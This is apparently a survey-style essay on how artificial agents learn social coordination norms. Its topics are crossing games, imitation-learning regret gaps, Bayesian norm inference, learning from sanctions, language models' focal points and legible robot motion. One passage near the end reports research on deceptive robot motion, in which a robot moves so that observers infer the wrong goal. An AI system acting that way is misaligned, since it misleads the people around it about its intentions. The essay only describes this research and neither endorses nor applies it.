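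Yu and colleagues gave their agent's practice partners a variety of random hidden preferences, without using any human data. The resulting agent did better than earlier agents when paired with models learned from human play, with hand-written partners with strong preferences, and with real people. Its advantage was larger with the hand-written partners than with the learned models. A test that uses only learned models may therefore understate how much trouble an agent will have with people who have unusual preferences.

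Another way to improve on the demonstrators is to add a reward. When Yang and colleagues argue that imitation misses the hidden structure of coordination, they cite *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2023 driving paper by Lu and colleagues. That paper combines imitation with reinforcement learning for difficult driving scenarios. A cloned driver that is also penalised for collisions can learn to depart from the recordings where people drove badly. But this is evidence for adding a reward rather than explicit norms, and a collision penalty would do nothing about the frightened pedestrian.

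### Situations that people never get into

People avoid some situations because they know what would happen there. Suppose cars have priority in a town, and drivers keep going and sound their horns when a pedestrian steps out late. Pedestrians therefore wait at the kerb, and a year of recordings may not contain a single late step. A car trained on those recordings has no example of how to respond to one. It might drive on when it should brake, or it might brake every time. If it always brakes, a pedestrian who steps out late gets 2 points for going first instead of 1 for waiting, and once people notice this, the car will rarely get through first. An outsider has the same difficulty learning a rule against staring if nobody stares while he is watching.

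Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, made this argument precise. They study a mediator, a system that privately recommends an action to each of several players, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. A new mediator learns by copying an expert one. Let *J*ᵢ be the total points that player *i* expects when everybody follows the recommendations, and let a mediator's *regret* be the most that any player could gain by disobeying it while the others obey. Tang and colleagues then compare the copy with the expert in two ways:

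value gap = the largest value, over all players *i*, of *J*ᵢ(expert) − *J*ᵢ(copy)

regret gap = regret(copy) − regret(expert)

The value gap measures how much worse off an obedient player is with the copy than with the original. The regret gap measures how much more a player could gain by disobeying the copy than by disobeying the original. A mediator with zero regret produces a correlated equilibrium, since nobody gains by ignoring it.

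With a single player, the two gaps are equal. With several players they can come apart completely, even if the copy reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game of *H* steps in which two players always receive the same points and choose among actions 1, 2 and 3:

- At the start, the expert tells both players to choose action 1. This puts them on a path that pays nothing, and they stay on it until the end.
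- If player 1 disobeys and chooses action 2, the pair ends up in a side state that obedient players never visit. There the expert would tell both to choose action 3, and player 1 would gain nothing from having disobeyed.
- The copy has no recordings from the side state, and happens to tell both players to choose action 1 there. If player 1 disobeys again and chooses action 2, the pair moves to a path that pays 1 point at each of *H* − 2 steps.

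Obedient players visit the same states and take the same actions under both mediators, so the value gap is zero. But the expert's regret is 0 and the copy's is *H* − 2, a gap of 10 points in a 12-step game and 22 in a 24-step game. Even unlimited recordings would not close the regret gap, because none would include the side state.

In this game, both players are better off if player 1 does not follow the copy's advice. The proof therefore shows that the advice is unstable, but not that it harms anyone. Harm requires some conflict of interest, such as the one between the car and the pedestrian who steps out late.

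The agent in the crossing study also controls only one player and gives the other no advice, so it isn't a mediator, and regret in Tang and colleagues' sense doesn't directly measure how well it coordinates. Their point about information still applies, because recordings can't show how people would have responded to a move that nobody made. Freihaut and colleagues proved a similar result without a mediator, for two players with directly opposed interests. They measured how far the copied strategies are from a Nash equilibrium, and found games in which this distance stays the same however many recordings there are. This holds for any method that learns about the players only from recordings, even if it is given the exact rules for how each action changes the state of the game.

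#### When copying does recover an equilibrium

Both results assume that the recorded players are in equilibrium and so have no reason to deviate from it, but real people deviate by accident. The crossing recordings include collisions, games where both players braked and games where a player changed course late, all of which show how people respond when things go wrong.

How much this helps depends on how often it happens. Tang and colleagues show that if the experts visit every state with a frequency of at least β, cloning keeps the regret gap below about ε*uH*/β, where ε is again the error rate and *u* plays the same role as μ in the DAgger bound. With ε = 0.01, *u* = 1 and *H* = 12, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 1.2 points if the rarest state makes up a tenth of the recordings. If it makes up a hundredth, the bound is 12 points, which guarantees nothing in a game of that length.

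In Freihaut and colleagues' analysis, a weaker condition is enough. Cloning approaches a Nash equilibrium if the recordings cover the situations a player would steer towards when playing the best response to the copy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) uses a small example to show that covering the moves that make sense against a person isn't enough. One player can move the game to a state where a competent opponent would beat her, so in equilibrium she never does. The copy of her opponent has therefore never learned to play there, and the move pays off against it. The same problem arises when someone steps out late in front of the car.

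*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) covers an easier case. It proves that cloning can learn a good approximate equilibrium from an expert with a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other players do, such as defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the narrow crossing, neither walker has a dominant strategy, because whether it is better to go or wait depends on what the other walker does. The result therefore doesn't apply to the problem that norms are supposed to solve.

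*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) is more encouraging for crossings. In games with a certain linear structure, the recordings only have to cover the relevant features of the situations, rather than every combination of state and action. If drivers respond mainly to who will arrive first, a copy could handle unseen combinations of position and speed. It still couldn't infer the response to a late step if the recordings contain nothing similar.

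Otherwise, somebody has to ask the expert. Tang and colleagues' method requires asking what the expert would do after every possible disobedience, and the number of possible disobediences grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues avoid this exponential growth, but the number of questions in their most self-contained method grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is now the permitted distance from equilibrium, so halving that distance multiplies the number of questions by 256. People may also be unable to answer, since they mostly follow tacit norms without thinking about them. It would probably be better to put them in the situation and watch what they do.

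Yang and colleagues had already partly done this by having their rule-based program sometimes push in or hold back. But they trained their imitators only on games between people. Adding the games against the program to the training data would be an easy way to find out how much of the imitators' weakness comes from situations missing from that data.

### What unlimited recordings would not fix

With unlimited recordings of the same people in the same conditions, and a network large enough to fit them, compounding errors would largely disappear because the copy would almost never make the first error. A network that outputs one speed and learns from the squared error would still average different actions, but one that first predicts the type of action would not. These two problems therefore come from small datasets and simple networks, although they may still matter a good deal in practice.

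The copy would still miss the nod, because the recordings leave it out. Better sensors or a longer memory could remove this limit on what the agent observes without changing the method. But an agent that reproduces people's faults has cloned them correctly, so to do better, the engineer needs a standard from outside the recordings, such as a score, a set of ratings or a norm. The engineer also needs one for situations that people never get into, unless people can be put in them.

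An explicit norm could cover both of these cases. For example, the rule "keep your priority if a pedestrian steps out late, unless you would hit her" specifies what the car should do in a situation that nobody recorded. But if every pedestrian in the recordings waits at the kerb, the engineer can't identify this rule from the recordings alone, because they fit equally well with a rule that cars must always stop for anyone who steps out.

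## Ways an agent can learn a norm

An engineer can learn more from recordings in which every pedestrian waits at the kerb by assuming that pedestrians want to cross without delay. If cars had to stop for anyone who stepped out, some pedestrians would probably not wait, so the recordings are evidence against such a rule. Engineers can also learn from how people react when somebody breaks a norm, how encounters that go well differ from those that go badly, and what people have written about how to behave.

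### Inferring a rule from what people pass up

Suppose an outsider walks through a village where ripe apples hang within reach of the path, and wonders whether a norm forbids picking them. Call the norm ν. When a villager does something, Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new belief:

P(ν | action) = P(action | ν) P(ν) / P(action)

P(ν) is the outsider's initial belief that the norm exists, P(action | ν) is how likely the action would be if it did, and P(action) is how likely the action was overall. Suppose the outsider's initial belief is 5 per cent. He thinks a hungry villager would pick an apple 80 per cent of the time if nothing forbade it, and 10 per cent if the norm forbade it. A villager would then walk past 90 per cent of the time with the norm and 20 per cent without it, which makes walking past 4.5 times as likely with the norm. The outsider's belief rises to 19 per cent after one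 villager walks past, 52 per cent after two, 83 per cent after three and 96 per cent after four.

Four villagers are enough because each of them passed up something worth having. If the apples were rotten, people would walk past just as often without the norm, and the outsider's belief would stay at 5 per cent however many people he watched. But if the apples look ripe and are actually sour, and only the villagers know this, he will become confident of a prohibition that doesn't exist.

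What people want may depend on the norm. In both stories that Tan and Ong showed to Americans, participants' answers about what a person wanted depended on whether they supposed that the norm existed. A villager who grew up with the norm may no longer feel like picking an apple. If she tells the outsider so, he will stop counting her as someone who passed up a benefit, even though the norm is why she doesn't want an apple.

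Oldenburg and Tan programmed agents to make this kind of inference in a simulated world with orchards, private plots and a river that gets dirty. Nobody has to supply figures like the 80 and 10 per cent. The learner works out how well each action would serve another agent, with and without the norm, and assumes that

P(action *a* in state *s* | ν) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q* is the reward the other agent can expect after *a*, minus a penalty if *a* breaks the norm. An apple is worth 1 point in this world, and the penalty is also 1. Ignoring everything else, an agent standing next to an apple would leave it 27 per cent of the time without the norm and 50 per cent with it. Each refusal is weaker evidence than in the village, and it would take ten of them to raise a belief from 5 per cent to above 95.

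The learner also needs a list of possible norms. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 by combining a few features, such as how dirty the river is, who owns a plot and what role an agent has. Some are sensible, such as a duty to clean the river, and others are pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing north. The learner started by giving each norm a probability of 5 per cent. It then watched three experienced agents follow five of the norms for 300 time steps, and adopted every norm whose probability reached 95 per cent.

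The learner found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it adopted were real. These figures imply that it typically adopted about 13 rules, of which about 4 were real. A quarter of the way through, 47 per cent of its adopted rules were real, but it had found only a quarter of the norms. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6 per cent of the rules the learner had adopted by the end were real.

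Some of the false rules came from situations that never arose. The cleaners kept the river from ever getting more than 55 per cent dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions and concluded that moving was forbidden. Other false rules were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a duty to clean at 40 per cent dirt when the real threshold was 30. The learner updated each rule separately to keep the calculation manageable, so evidence for a real norm also counted in favour of similar rules.

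One real norm, that farmers must pay the cleaners in apples, was hard to learn. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and an agent that tries to comply and fails can look like one that has no such duty. The learner's belief in this norm averaged only 40 per cent at the end.

Even so, 300 steps is very little experience. According to Oldenburg and Tan, methods that learn norms by trial and error, without planning, need millions of steps. Their learner could learn so quickly because it already had a reasonably accurate model of how the world works and what the other agents want. An engineer who builds a self-driving car has no such model of pedestrians. If the car adopted nine imaginary prohibitions along with four real norms, it would probably hesitate in places where people expect it to go.

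### Learning from approval and punishment

Suppose a fifth villager does pick an apple. The norm makes this eight times less likely, so the outsider's belief drops from 96 to 73 per cent. Then a neighbour shouts at the villager. If people shout in such cases 30 per cent of the time when there is a norm and 2 per cent of the time when there isn't, the belief rises to 98 per cent, which is higher than before the villager picked the apple. The shout is also more direct evidence of what villagers expect of one another, and Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires such expectations.

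In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used such reactions to train groups of agents by reinforcement learning. Each agent can punish others nearby by zapping them with a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and leaving it alone counts as approval. Every agent can read a record of all these occasions, including what the potential punisher saw and did. Agents also change colour according to their recent behaviour, so others can judge behaviour they didn't see.

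Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts from observations of another agent whether the group would disapprove of it. The designers also built in a motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. They tested the agents in two problems where everyone gains if all contribute, but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. Groups of these agents shirked less, settled on the same way of cooperating, and earned more per agent.

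This works through a bandwagon effect. Early in training, the agents act more or less at random, and some patterns of behaviour and punishment arise by chance. The classifiers learn these patterns, the agents punish accordingly, and the patterns get stronger. A group can therefore end up with a worse norm than others it might have reached, as human groups sometimes do.

These agents created norms among themselves, whereas a car would have to learn norms that people already have. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that it could learn these from car horns and one-star reviews. Cars could save every honk, and what led up to it, to a shared database and use it to adapt to a particular city's driving customs. One advantage is that people don't have to reveal their rewards, which they couldn't do anyway.

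However, the method assumes that everyone knows which events are punishments, even though drivers also honk to warn each other. It also treats silence as approval, but a pedestrian frightened by a car will often not object. Yang and colleagues could not have used this method with their recordings, because players in the crossing game can only change speed and have no separate way to object.

### Comparing good encounters with bad ones

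In the crossing study, Yang and colleagues instead looked for differences between successful and unsuccessful games. They sorted the games between people by total score. A game without a collision can earn between 50 and 150 points, and they divided this range into three equal bands. They split each band by whether the vehicle or the pedestrian passed first, which gave six categories, C1 to C6. All games with a collision went into a seventh, C7.

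| Categories | Total score | Time both players spend changing speed | Typical game |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | 116.7 to 150 | Up to 2 seconds | One speeds up, the other holds its speed |
| C3, C4 | 83.3 to 116.7 | 2 to 4 seconds | Both speed up, then one brakes to yield |
| C5, C6 | 50 to 83.3 | More than 4 seconds | Both speed up, then both brake before one passes |
| C7 | −250 | Any | Neither yields and they collide |

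The times in the third column follow from the scoring rule and include at most three seconds per player, because changing speed carries no penalty after that.

Next, Yang and colleagues tracked two principles through the average game in each category. For the first, which they called outcome predictability, they measured their network's uncertainty about how the game would end. This uncertainty fell early in C1 and C2, around the middle of the game in C3 to C6, and only late in C7. For the second, which they called value alignment, they added two angles, one per player, that express how much weight each player gives to the other's payoff. The sum settled near 90 degrees quickly in C1 and C2 and after a dip in C3 and C4. It swung back and forth in C5 and C6 and stayed below 90 in C7.

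The third principle, advantage awareness, was based on who passed first. The player who started closer or faster usually passed first, and the vehicle tended to do so when neither had a head start.

This method needs many recorded encounters and a way to tell good ones from bad. It produces a few quantities with target values. For example, Yang and colleagues added up the uncertainty over each game and looked for a cut-off between the best games and the rest. They chose 5.27, halfway between the upper quartile of C1 and C2 and the lower quartile of C3 and C4. Unlike behaviour cloning, the method learns from failed games without copying them.

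#### Norms or descriptions of high scores?

The categories are defined by score, so any feature of high-scoring play will distinguish them, even if it has nothing to do with norms. The clearest example is in the third column. Players in C1 and C2 hardly touch the keys, because a game with longer key presses would have landed in a lower category. The rule "change your speed as little as possible" separates the categories perfectly, but it is advice on how to score points, not a social norm. The angles used for value alignment are calculated from the players' speeds, so they may partly reflect the same fact.

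Yang and colleagues also chose the measures. They took the angles from psychology, and the idea that an encounter should be easy to read has a history in robotics. Both choices are reasonable, but the team doesn't report trying other measures, so we can't tell whether these separate good games from bad ones better than others would. For advantage awareness, they didn't compare good and bad games. They argue that collisions happen when players fail to respect an advantage, but their passing-order results pool C1 to C6 and leave out the collisions.

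Bicchieri's definition of a norm also requires expectations, and nobody asked the players whom they expected to go first or whether they blamed a partner who pushed in. The vehicle's tendency to go first might be a habit players brought from real streets. But the pedestrian loses more points than the vehicle in a collision, so someone who had never seen a street might also expect the pedestrian to back down.

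The method still has some merit, because norms that solve coordination problems should help people score well, which makes high-scoring games a sensible place to look for them. And if two strangers settle who goes first within a second or two, they probably had matching expectations, so early certainty about the outcome would be a sign of those expectations. The three principles are therefore good candidates for norms, but comparing the categories can't confirm that they are. A better test would be to pause some games, ask both players who they think will go first, and ask afterwards whether the other player behaved badly. If the three measures predicted the answers among games with the same score, it would be much more plausible that they capture norms.

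### Drawing on what language models absorbed from text

The text used to train language models contains many descriptions of people queuing, apologising and giving way. A model may therefore already have learned many norms, and an engineer can ask it about them without collecting new data.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 models share focal points, the options that stand out to everyone. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some respondents just picked an answer, others guessed what a partner would pick, and others tried to match a partner. The researchers scored each group by multiplying the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer by the number of options. Choosing at random would score about 1. If seven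 out of ten respondents choose the same one of four options and the other three each choose a different one, the chance of a match is 42/90, and the score is 1.9.

The main results come from seven openly available models. When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When people were trying to match each other, they agreed about as much as the models did, and clearly more on the Nottingham questions. The models tended to choose the middle option, while people also used cultural associations. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

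Having a model reason for longer did not help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in a list that Aharon and colleagues had shuffled. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

This score measures whether the models agree with each other, not whether they agree with people. If every person chose Grand Central and every model chose Times Square, both groups would get a perfect score, but no person would meet a model.

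In a second game, Aharon and colleagues matched models with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. Two players each decide, without talking, which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With the larger of two related models, people averaged 32 points and the model 28.5. With the smaller one, which coordinated worse, people averaged only 19, while the model still averaged 28.5.

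#### Knowing a norm and applying it in time

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether models can use norms to understand what somebody means. For example, a host who is laying the table and asks a robot for "the cup" presumably wants a clean one, even if a dirty one is closer, and the robot has to know this norm to work out which cup she means. According to the paper, earlier collections of norms mostly covered moral judgements and etiquette rather than physical situations. The new tests, which people checked, involve everyday tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving. Even the strongest models tested identified and applied the norms inconsistently, especially when a norm was implicit or vague or conflicted with another.

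These tests still give the model a description in words and time to answer. At a crossing, a model that would correctly answer "the car should let her finish crossing" must also recognise such a case from a list of positions and speeds, then turn the norm into a target speed before the situation changes. In one second, a vehicle at its usual starting speed covers a tenth of the distance to the conflict point, so an answer that takes a second is based on outdated positions and speeds. People manage because cues trigger their response without deliberation. Oldenburg and Tan point out that learning to produce behaviour that complies with a norm is generally harder than learning to recognise it.

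Yang and colleagues found signs of this difficulty even when the models had time to answer. People held their speed in a third of the keyframes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 67 per cent of the time when given only a description of the task, and 70 per cent when the prompt also told it to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own speed. Adding this step hardly changed how often any of the five models they tested sped up, braked or held its speed. The models either predicted badly or didn't use their predictions, and the published figures don't show which.

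A language model's knowledge might be more useful as a starting point for learning from observation. Oldenburg and Tan suggest, but did not test, using a language model to estimate how probable each norm is before the learner observes any behaviour. The model would presumably assign a probability close to zero to a ban on moving while facing north, and so prevent some of the false rules their learner adopted.

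### Instructions, constraints and reward terms

Once an engineer has identified a norm, the simplest way to build it into an agent is to write it as an instruction. Yang and colleagues put their three principles into a prompt and supplied the model with up to 20 recent readings of the relevant measures. According to the prompt, for example, accumulated uncertainty above 5.27 means that the game is deadlocked and the model should take clear action. Anybody can read and change such an instruction. Yang and colleagues call their principles "constraints", but they instruct the model to balance them against one another, and nothing prevents it from choosing a speed that goes against all three.

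A strict constraint removes options before the agent chooses, so the agent can't break the norm however large the reward. For example, an engineer could block every speed at which the car would hit the pedestrian. Oldenburg and Tan's agents treat obligations in a similar way. When the river gets too dirty, a cleaner stops collecting apples and works only towards getting it clean. The drawback is that the agent has to follow a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Two constraints can also conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action, so the engineer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

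A reward term makes breaking the norm costly but not impossible. In its general form, Oldenburg and Tan's framework replaces an agent's ordinary reward *R* with

*R*′ = *R* − Σ P(ν) *C*(ν)

where the sum covers the norms that the agent's behaviour would break, P(ν) is its belief that the norm exists, and *C*(ν) is the cost of breaking it. If an apple is worth 1 point and the cost is 2, the agent leaves the apple alone once its belief exceeds 50 per cent. An uncertain norm therefore has some influence, but if the apple were worth 3 points, the agent would take it even if it were sure of the norm.

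Yang and colleagues also tried this form, training one agent by reinforcement learning with rewards based on the task alone and another with norm terms added. The second agent loses reward when the accumulated uncertainty exceeds 5.27 or when the two angles don't add up to 90 degrees, and it gains reward when the players' expected total score rises. Yang and colleagues say that its rewards cover all three principles, but their formula has no separate term for advantage awareness. For this agent, they also raised the weight on the forecast probability of a collision from 0.015 to 0.030 and lowered the weight on the agent's own progress from 0.035 to 0.025. If the second agent crashes less, the heavier collision penalty may be the reason rather than the norms.

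## Outcome predictability: letting the other side see how the encounter will end

Outcome predictability is the idea that both sides should be able to tell early how an encounter will end. It grew out of research on how robots move around people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two qualities that are easy to confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer expects of a robot whose goal she already knows. It is *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. If ξ is the robot's movement so far and *g* is its goal, then

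predictable motion = the ξ that maximises P(ξ | *g*)

legible motion = the ξ that maximises P(*g* | ξ)

Suppose that 60 per cent of drivers who stop for a pedestrian hold their speed until they are close, and 10 per cent brake firmly from far away. Of those who don't stop, 90 per cent hold their speed over the same stretch and 1 per cent brake firmly for some other reason. The pedestrian starts out thinking that both kinds of driver are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car will stop is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent, if it holds its speed, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 per cent, if it brakes early. Holding speed is the more predictable behaviour for a driver who is going to stop, because it is six times as likely as early braking, but early braking is much more legible because it gives the pedestrian stronger evidence that the car will stop.

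In this line of research, people typically watch the first part of a recorded reaching motion, guess its goal and rate their confidence. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict. Legible motion often involves some exaggeration. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration within a certain range helped people read a robot's goal, but that exaggeration beyond this range confused them and made them less confident.

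### What a robot in a hallway should make clear

Someone watching a robot arm wants to know what it will pick up, but someone who meets a robot in a hallway already knows it is heading for the other end and needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compares these two kinds of information. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot drove towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot.

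| What the robot's movement conveyed | Time between settling the conflict and closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever passing side was emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A random side, which the robot kept to | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
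| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

A conflict counts as settled once the walker and robot would pass at least 0.8 metres apart at their current velocities, and this stays true until they pass. When the robot signalled a passing side, conflicts were settled about a second earlier than when it signalled its destination or nothing. People also changed speed less abruptly.

Goyal and colleagues decided to analyse the settling times only after the experiment. A wide swerve also creates clearance even if the person infers nothing from it. Participants gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was headed. The timing therefore shows that encounters went more smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the robot sooner.

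In 69 per cent of all encounters, the person and the robot passed each other on the customary side. The robot that picked its side at random went against this custom about half the time, yet conflicts with it still settled much earlier than conflicts with the robot that signalled nothing. An early signal can apparently substitute in part for a convention, at least when the robot moves at only 0.33 metres per second and there is time to react.

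### Game entropy

In the crossing study, the outcome-prediction network estimates P(outcome | movement), where the movement is the last second of play. Like legibility, this involves inferring what will happen from what someone has seen, so "outcome legibility" would have been a more accurate name. The study doesn't measure predictability in Dragan and colleagues' sense, which would mean braking the way yielding drivers usually do. Outcome predictability differs from legibility in that the passing order depends on both players, whereas a robot arm's goal depends only on the robot. One player can therefore make her intention obvious and still leave the outcome open.

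Yang and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the forecast by its Shannon entropy, which they call game entropy. If *p*ₚ, *p*ᵥ and *p*꜀ are the probabilities that the pedestrian passes first, that the vehicle passes first and that they collide, then

*h* = −(*p*ₚ log₂ *p*ₚ + *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ + *p*꜀ log₂ *p*꜀)

*h* is measured in bits. It is highest when all three outcomes have a probability of 1/3, where *h* = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, *h* = 0.9 × 0.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.57 bits. If one outcome is certain, *h* is zero.

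An earlier paper, *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (2020), used the same quantity to choose actions. Each simulated car predicts a range of possible futures, groups them by how the cars get past one another, and picks the speed that leaves the least entropy over these outcomes. Yang and colleagues started from recordings of people. In these, the entropy fell early in the best games, around halfway through the other games that ended safely, and only late in those that ended in a collision. They stretched all games to the same length before averaging, so these timings are fractions of a game rather than seconds.

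### How uncertainty adds up to 5.27

To get one number per game, Yang and colleagues add up the entropy over time:

*H* = ∫ *h* d*t*

from the start of the game to the end. An encounter that stays completely uncertain accumulates 1.58 bits per second, and so crosses their threshold of 5.27 after about 3.3 seconds, a little over halfway through an average game. At a steady 0.57 bits, it would take 9.3 seconds.

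The threshold lies halfway between the upper quartile of the best games and the lower quartile of the next-best group. If the best games' upper quartile is below the next group's lower quartile, at least three quarters of each group fall on the expected side. But Yang and colleagues chose the threshold using the same games it separates, and don't report testing it on others. The games just above it also ended safely, usually after one player braked to yield, but the prompt for the norm-informed agent describes any game above the 5.27 threshold as deadlocked.

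Because *H* is a sum over time, it also depends on how long a game lasts. A game in which neither player touches a key lasts at least nine seconds, so its entropy would have to average less than 0.59 bits to keep *H* below the threshold. Such a game earns the maximum of 150 points if the players miss each other. *H* also can't decrease. If the first 3.4 seconds are completely uncertain and the vehicle then clearly brakes, the outcome is no longer in doubt, but for the rest of the game the agent's prompt still includes the instruction to take clear action to break the deadlock. The instruction doesn't specify whether to speed up or brake, so two agents with the same prompt could both speed up.

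The threshold of 5.27 also depends on Yang and colleagues' choice to divide the network's raw outputs by 4 before calculating entropy. For raw outputs of 4, 0 and 0, the division raises the entropy from 0.26 to 1.41 bits, so a game that stayed at this forecast would cross the threshold after 3.7 seconds rather than about 21. For the entropy to fall to 0.57 bits, the raw outputs would have to favour one outcome over each of the others by about 100,000 to 1. Games measured in the same way can still be compared, but another team couldn't reuse 5.27 with a different network or setting.

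### Certain crashes and other misleading readings

A forecast of 90 per cent for a collision and 5 per cent for each of the two safe outcomes has an entropy of 0.57 bits. A forecast of 90 per cent that the pedestrian passes first and 5 per cent for each of the other outcomes has the same entropy, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which outcome they favour.

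A crash could even stay below the threshold. If both players accelerate to top speed from a balanced start, they collide after about 4.75 seconds. If the network gives every outcome equal probability for the first two seconds and gives a collision 90 per cent probability after that, the total entropy is only 4.7. In the recorded crashes, the network usually reached that level of confidence much later, so a crash with such a low total would be unusual among people. But a learning agent rewarded only for low entropy would have no reason to avoid one.

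Partial uncertainty causes a similar problem. The entropy is 1 bit if either player is equally likely to pass first and a collision is impossible. It is also 1 bit if the pedestrian will either pass first or be hit, with equal probability. An engineer can tell these cases apart by splitting the entropy into two parts:

*h* = *h*(crash or no crash) + (1 − *p*꜀) × *h*(who passes first, if there is no crash)

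The whole bit of entropy comes from uncertainty about who will pass first in the safe encounter, and about whether there will be a crash in the dangerous one. An agent could then try to reduce uncertainty about the passing order, while a separate penalty kept the probability of a collision low. The agents in the crossing study have separate collision penalties, so they don't rely on entropy for safety.

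A player who always charges is a harder case, because the games may end safely. The aggressive version of the rule-based program usually accelerated as hard as it could once both players were near the conflict point. A player who does this in every encounter is easy to predict. If the other player holds speed, the game can be among the best, and its entropy falls early. Low entropy is therefore no better evidence of consideration than a high total score.

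### Signalling as a threat

Game theorists have long known that a player can win by removing uncertainty. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both die. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives the example of a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver can now only swerve or crash. According to Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, Schelling noted that the game "virtually disappears if there is no uncertainty", and that the way to win is to leave the opponent the last clear chance to avoid the crash. Fontaine (2024) traces the history of such commitments and describes them as a case where seemingly irrational behaviour helps people achieve their goals.

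The same thing works at the narrow crossing. Once A has visibly committed to going, B gets 0 points by going and 1 by waiting, so B waits and A gets 2. In the crossing game, pushing ahead stops being worthwhile for a pedestrian once she thinks a crash is more than about 14 per cent likely. A car that speeds up early may easily convince her of that, but it makes the outcome clear by frightening her.

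A commitment can also be considerate. In the virtual-reality crossing in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a driverless car starts braking 35 metres away and always stops. Like the charging car, it removes uncertainty, but it lets the pedestrian go first.

Goyal and colleagues measured who does the avoiding, but their method would not always distinguish these two cars. At each moment, they compared what each side did with what would have happened if it had kept its previous velocity, to calculate how much each had reduced the conflict. If the pedestrian holds her speed, a car that brakes early gets nearly all the credit, but so does one that speeds up and clears the crossing before she arrives. An engineer would also need to check whether the car or the pedestrian went first.

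The people in the hallway seemed to care whether the robot took them into account, even when its signal was clear. Conflicts settled about equally early whether the robot chose a side at random or chose the side the person seemed less likely to take. Yet people rated the random-side robot as less competent and more discomforting, and one complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". The robot was too slow to threaten anybody, so these ratings reflect inconvenience rather than fear, and people would probably object more strongly to a car that behaved this way.

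Signals can also be false. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, in which a robot moves so that observers infer the wrong goal. A driver could speed up to make a pedestrian stop, while planning to brake if she didn't. Until he braked, the forecast might have low entropy but be wrong.

### Whose forecast counts

Game entropy measures a network's uncertainty, but coordination depends on what the two players expect. Each player knows their own plan, which the network isn't given. Suppose A and B both mean to go first, and each is sure the other will wait. Neither is uncertain, yet they are about to collide. Both players therefore need to be confident of the same outcome, which measuring each player's confidence separately wouldn't show.

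The network can also be uncertain when the players are not. If the members of one group have got used to letting the vehicle go first, they may know the outcome during the countdown, but a network trained on many groups with different habits cannot predict it until somebody moves.

A partner who isn't paying attention may be less certain than the network. Goyal and colleagues model a pedestrian's belief that the robot has goal *g* as

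P(*g* | ξ) = exp(−*C*(ξ, *g*)/λ) / Σ exp(−*C*(ξ, *g*′)/λ)

where *C* is low when the movement suits the goal, the sum covers all possible goals *g*′, and λ is higher the more distracted the pedestrian is. If there are two passing sides with costs of 1 and 2, a pedestrian with λ = 1 gives the likelier side 73 per cent, and one with λ = 4 gives it 56 per cent. Mathematically, λ does the same thing as the 4 by which Yang and colleagues divide their network's outputs. They chose that number to smooth out fluctuations, and not to match how closely their participants were watching.

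In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people listen to a recording and answer questions about it on a phone while they walked. Conflicts still settled earlier with the two adaptive robots (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach) than with the robot that signalled nothing (0.81 seconds). But the distracted walkers' ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. Legible movement may therefore help people who barely notice it, and studies that rely on ratings could miss the benefit.

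People can predict a robot's behaviour more accurately while feeling less confident, so confidence ratings alone can misrepresent how legible the robot is. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. When the robot gave no signal, people were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing at random among the six answers. When it leaned, crouched or gestured with a limb, they were right 44 per cent of the time, but their average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

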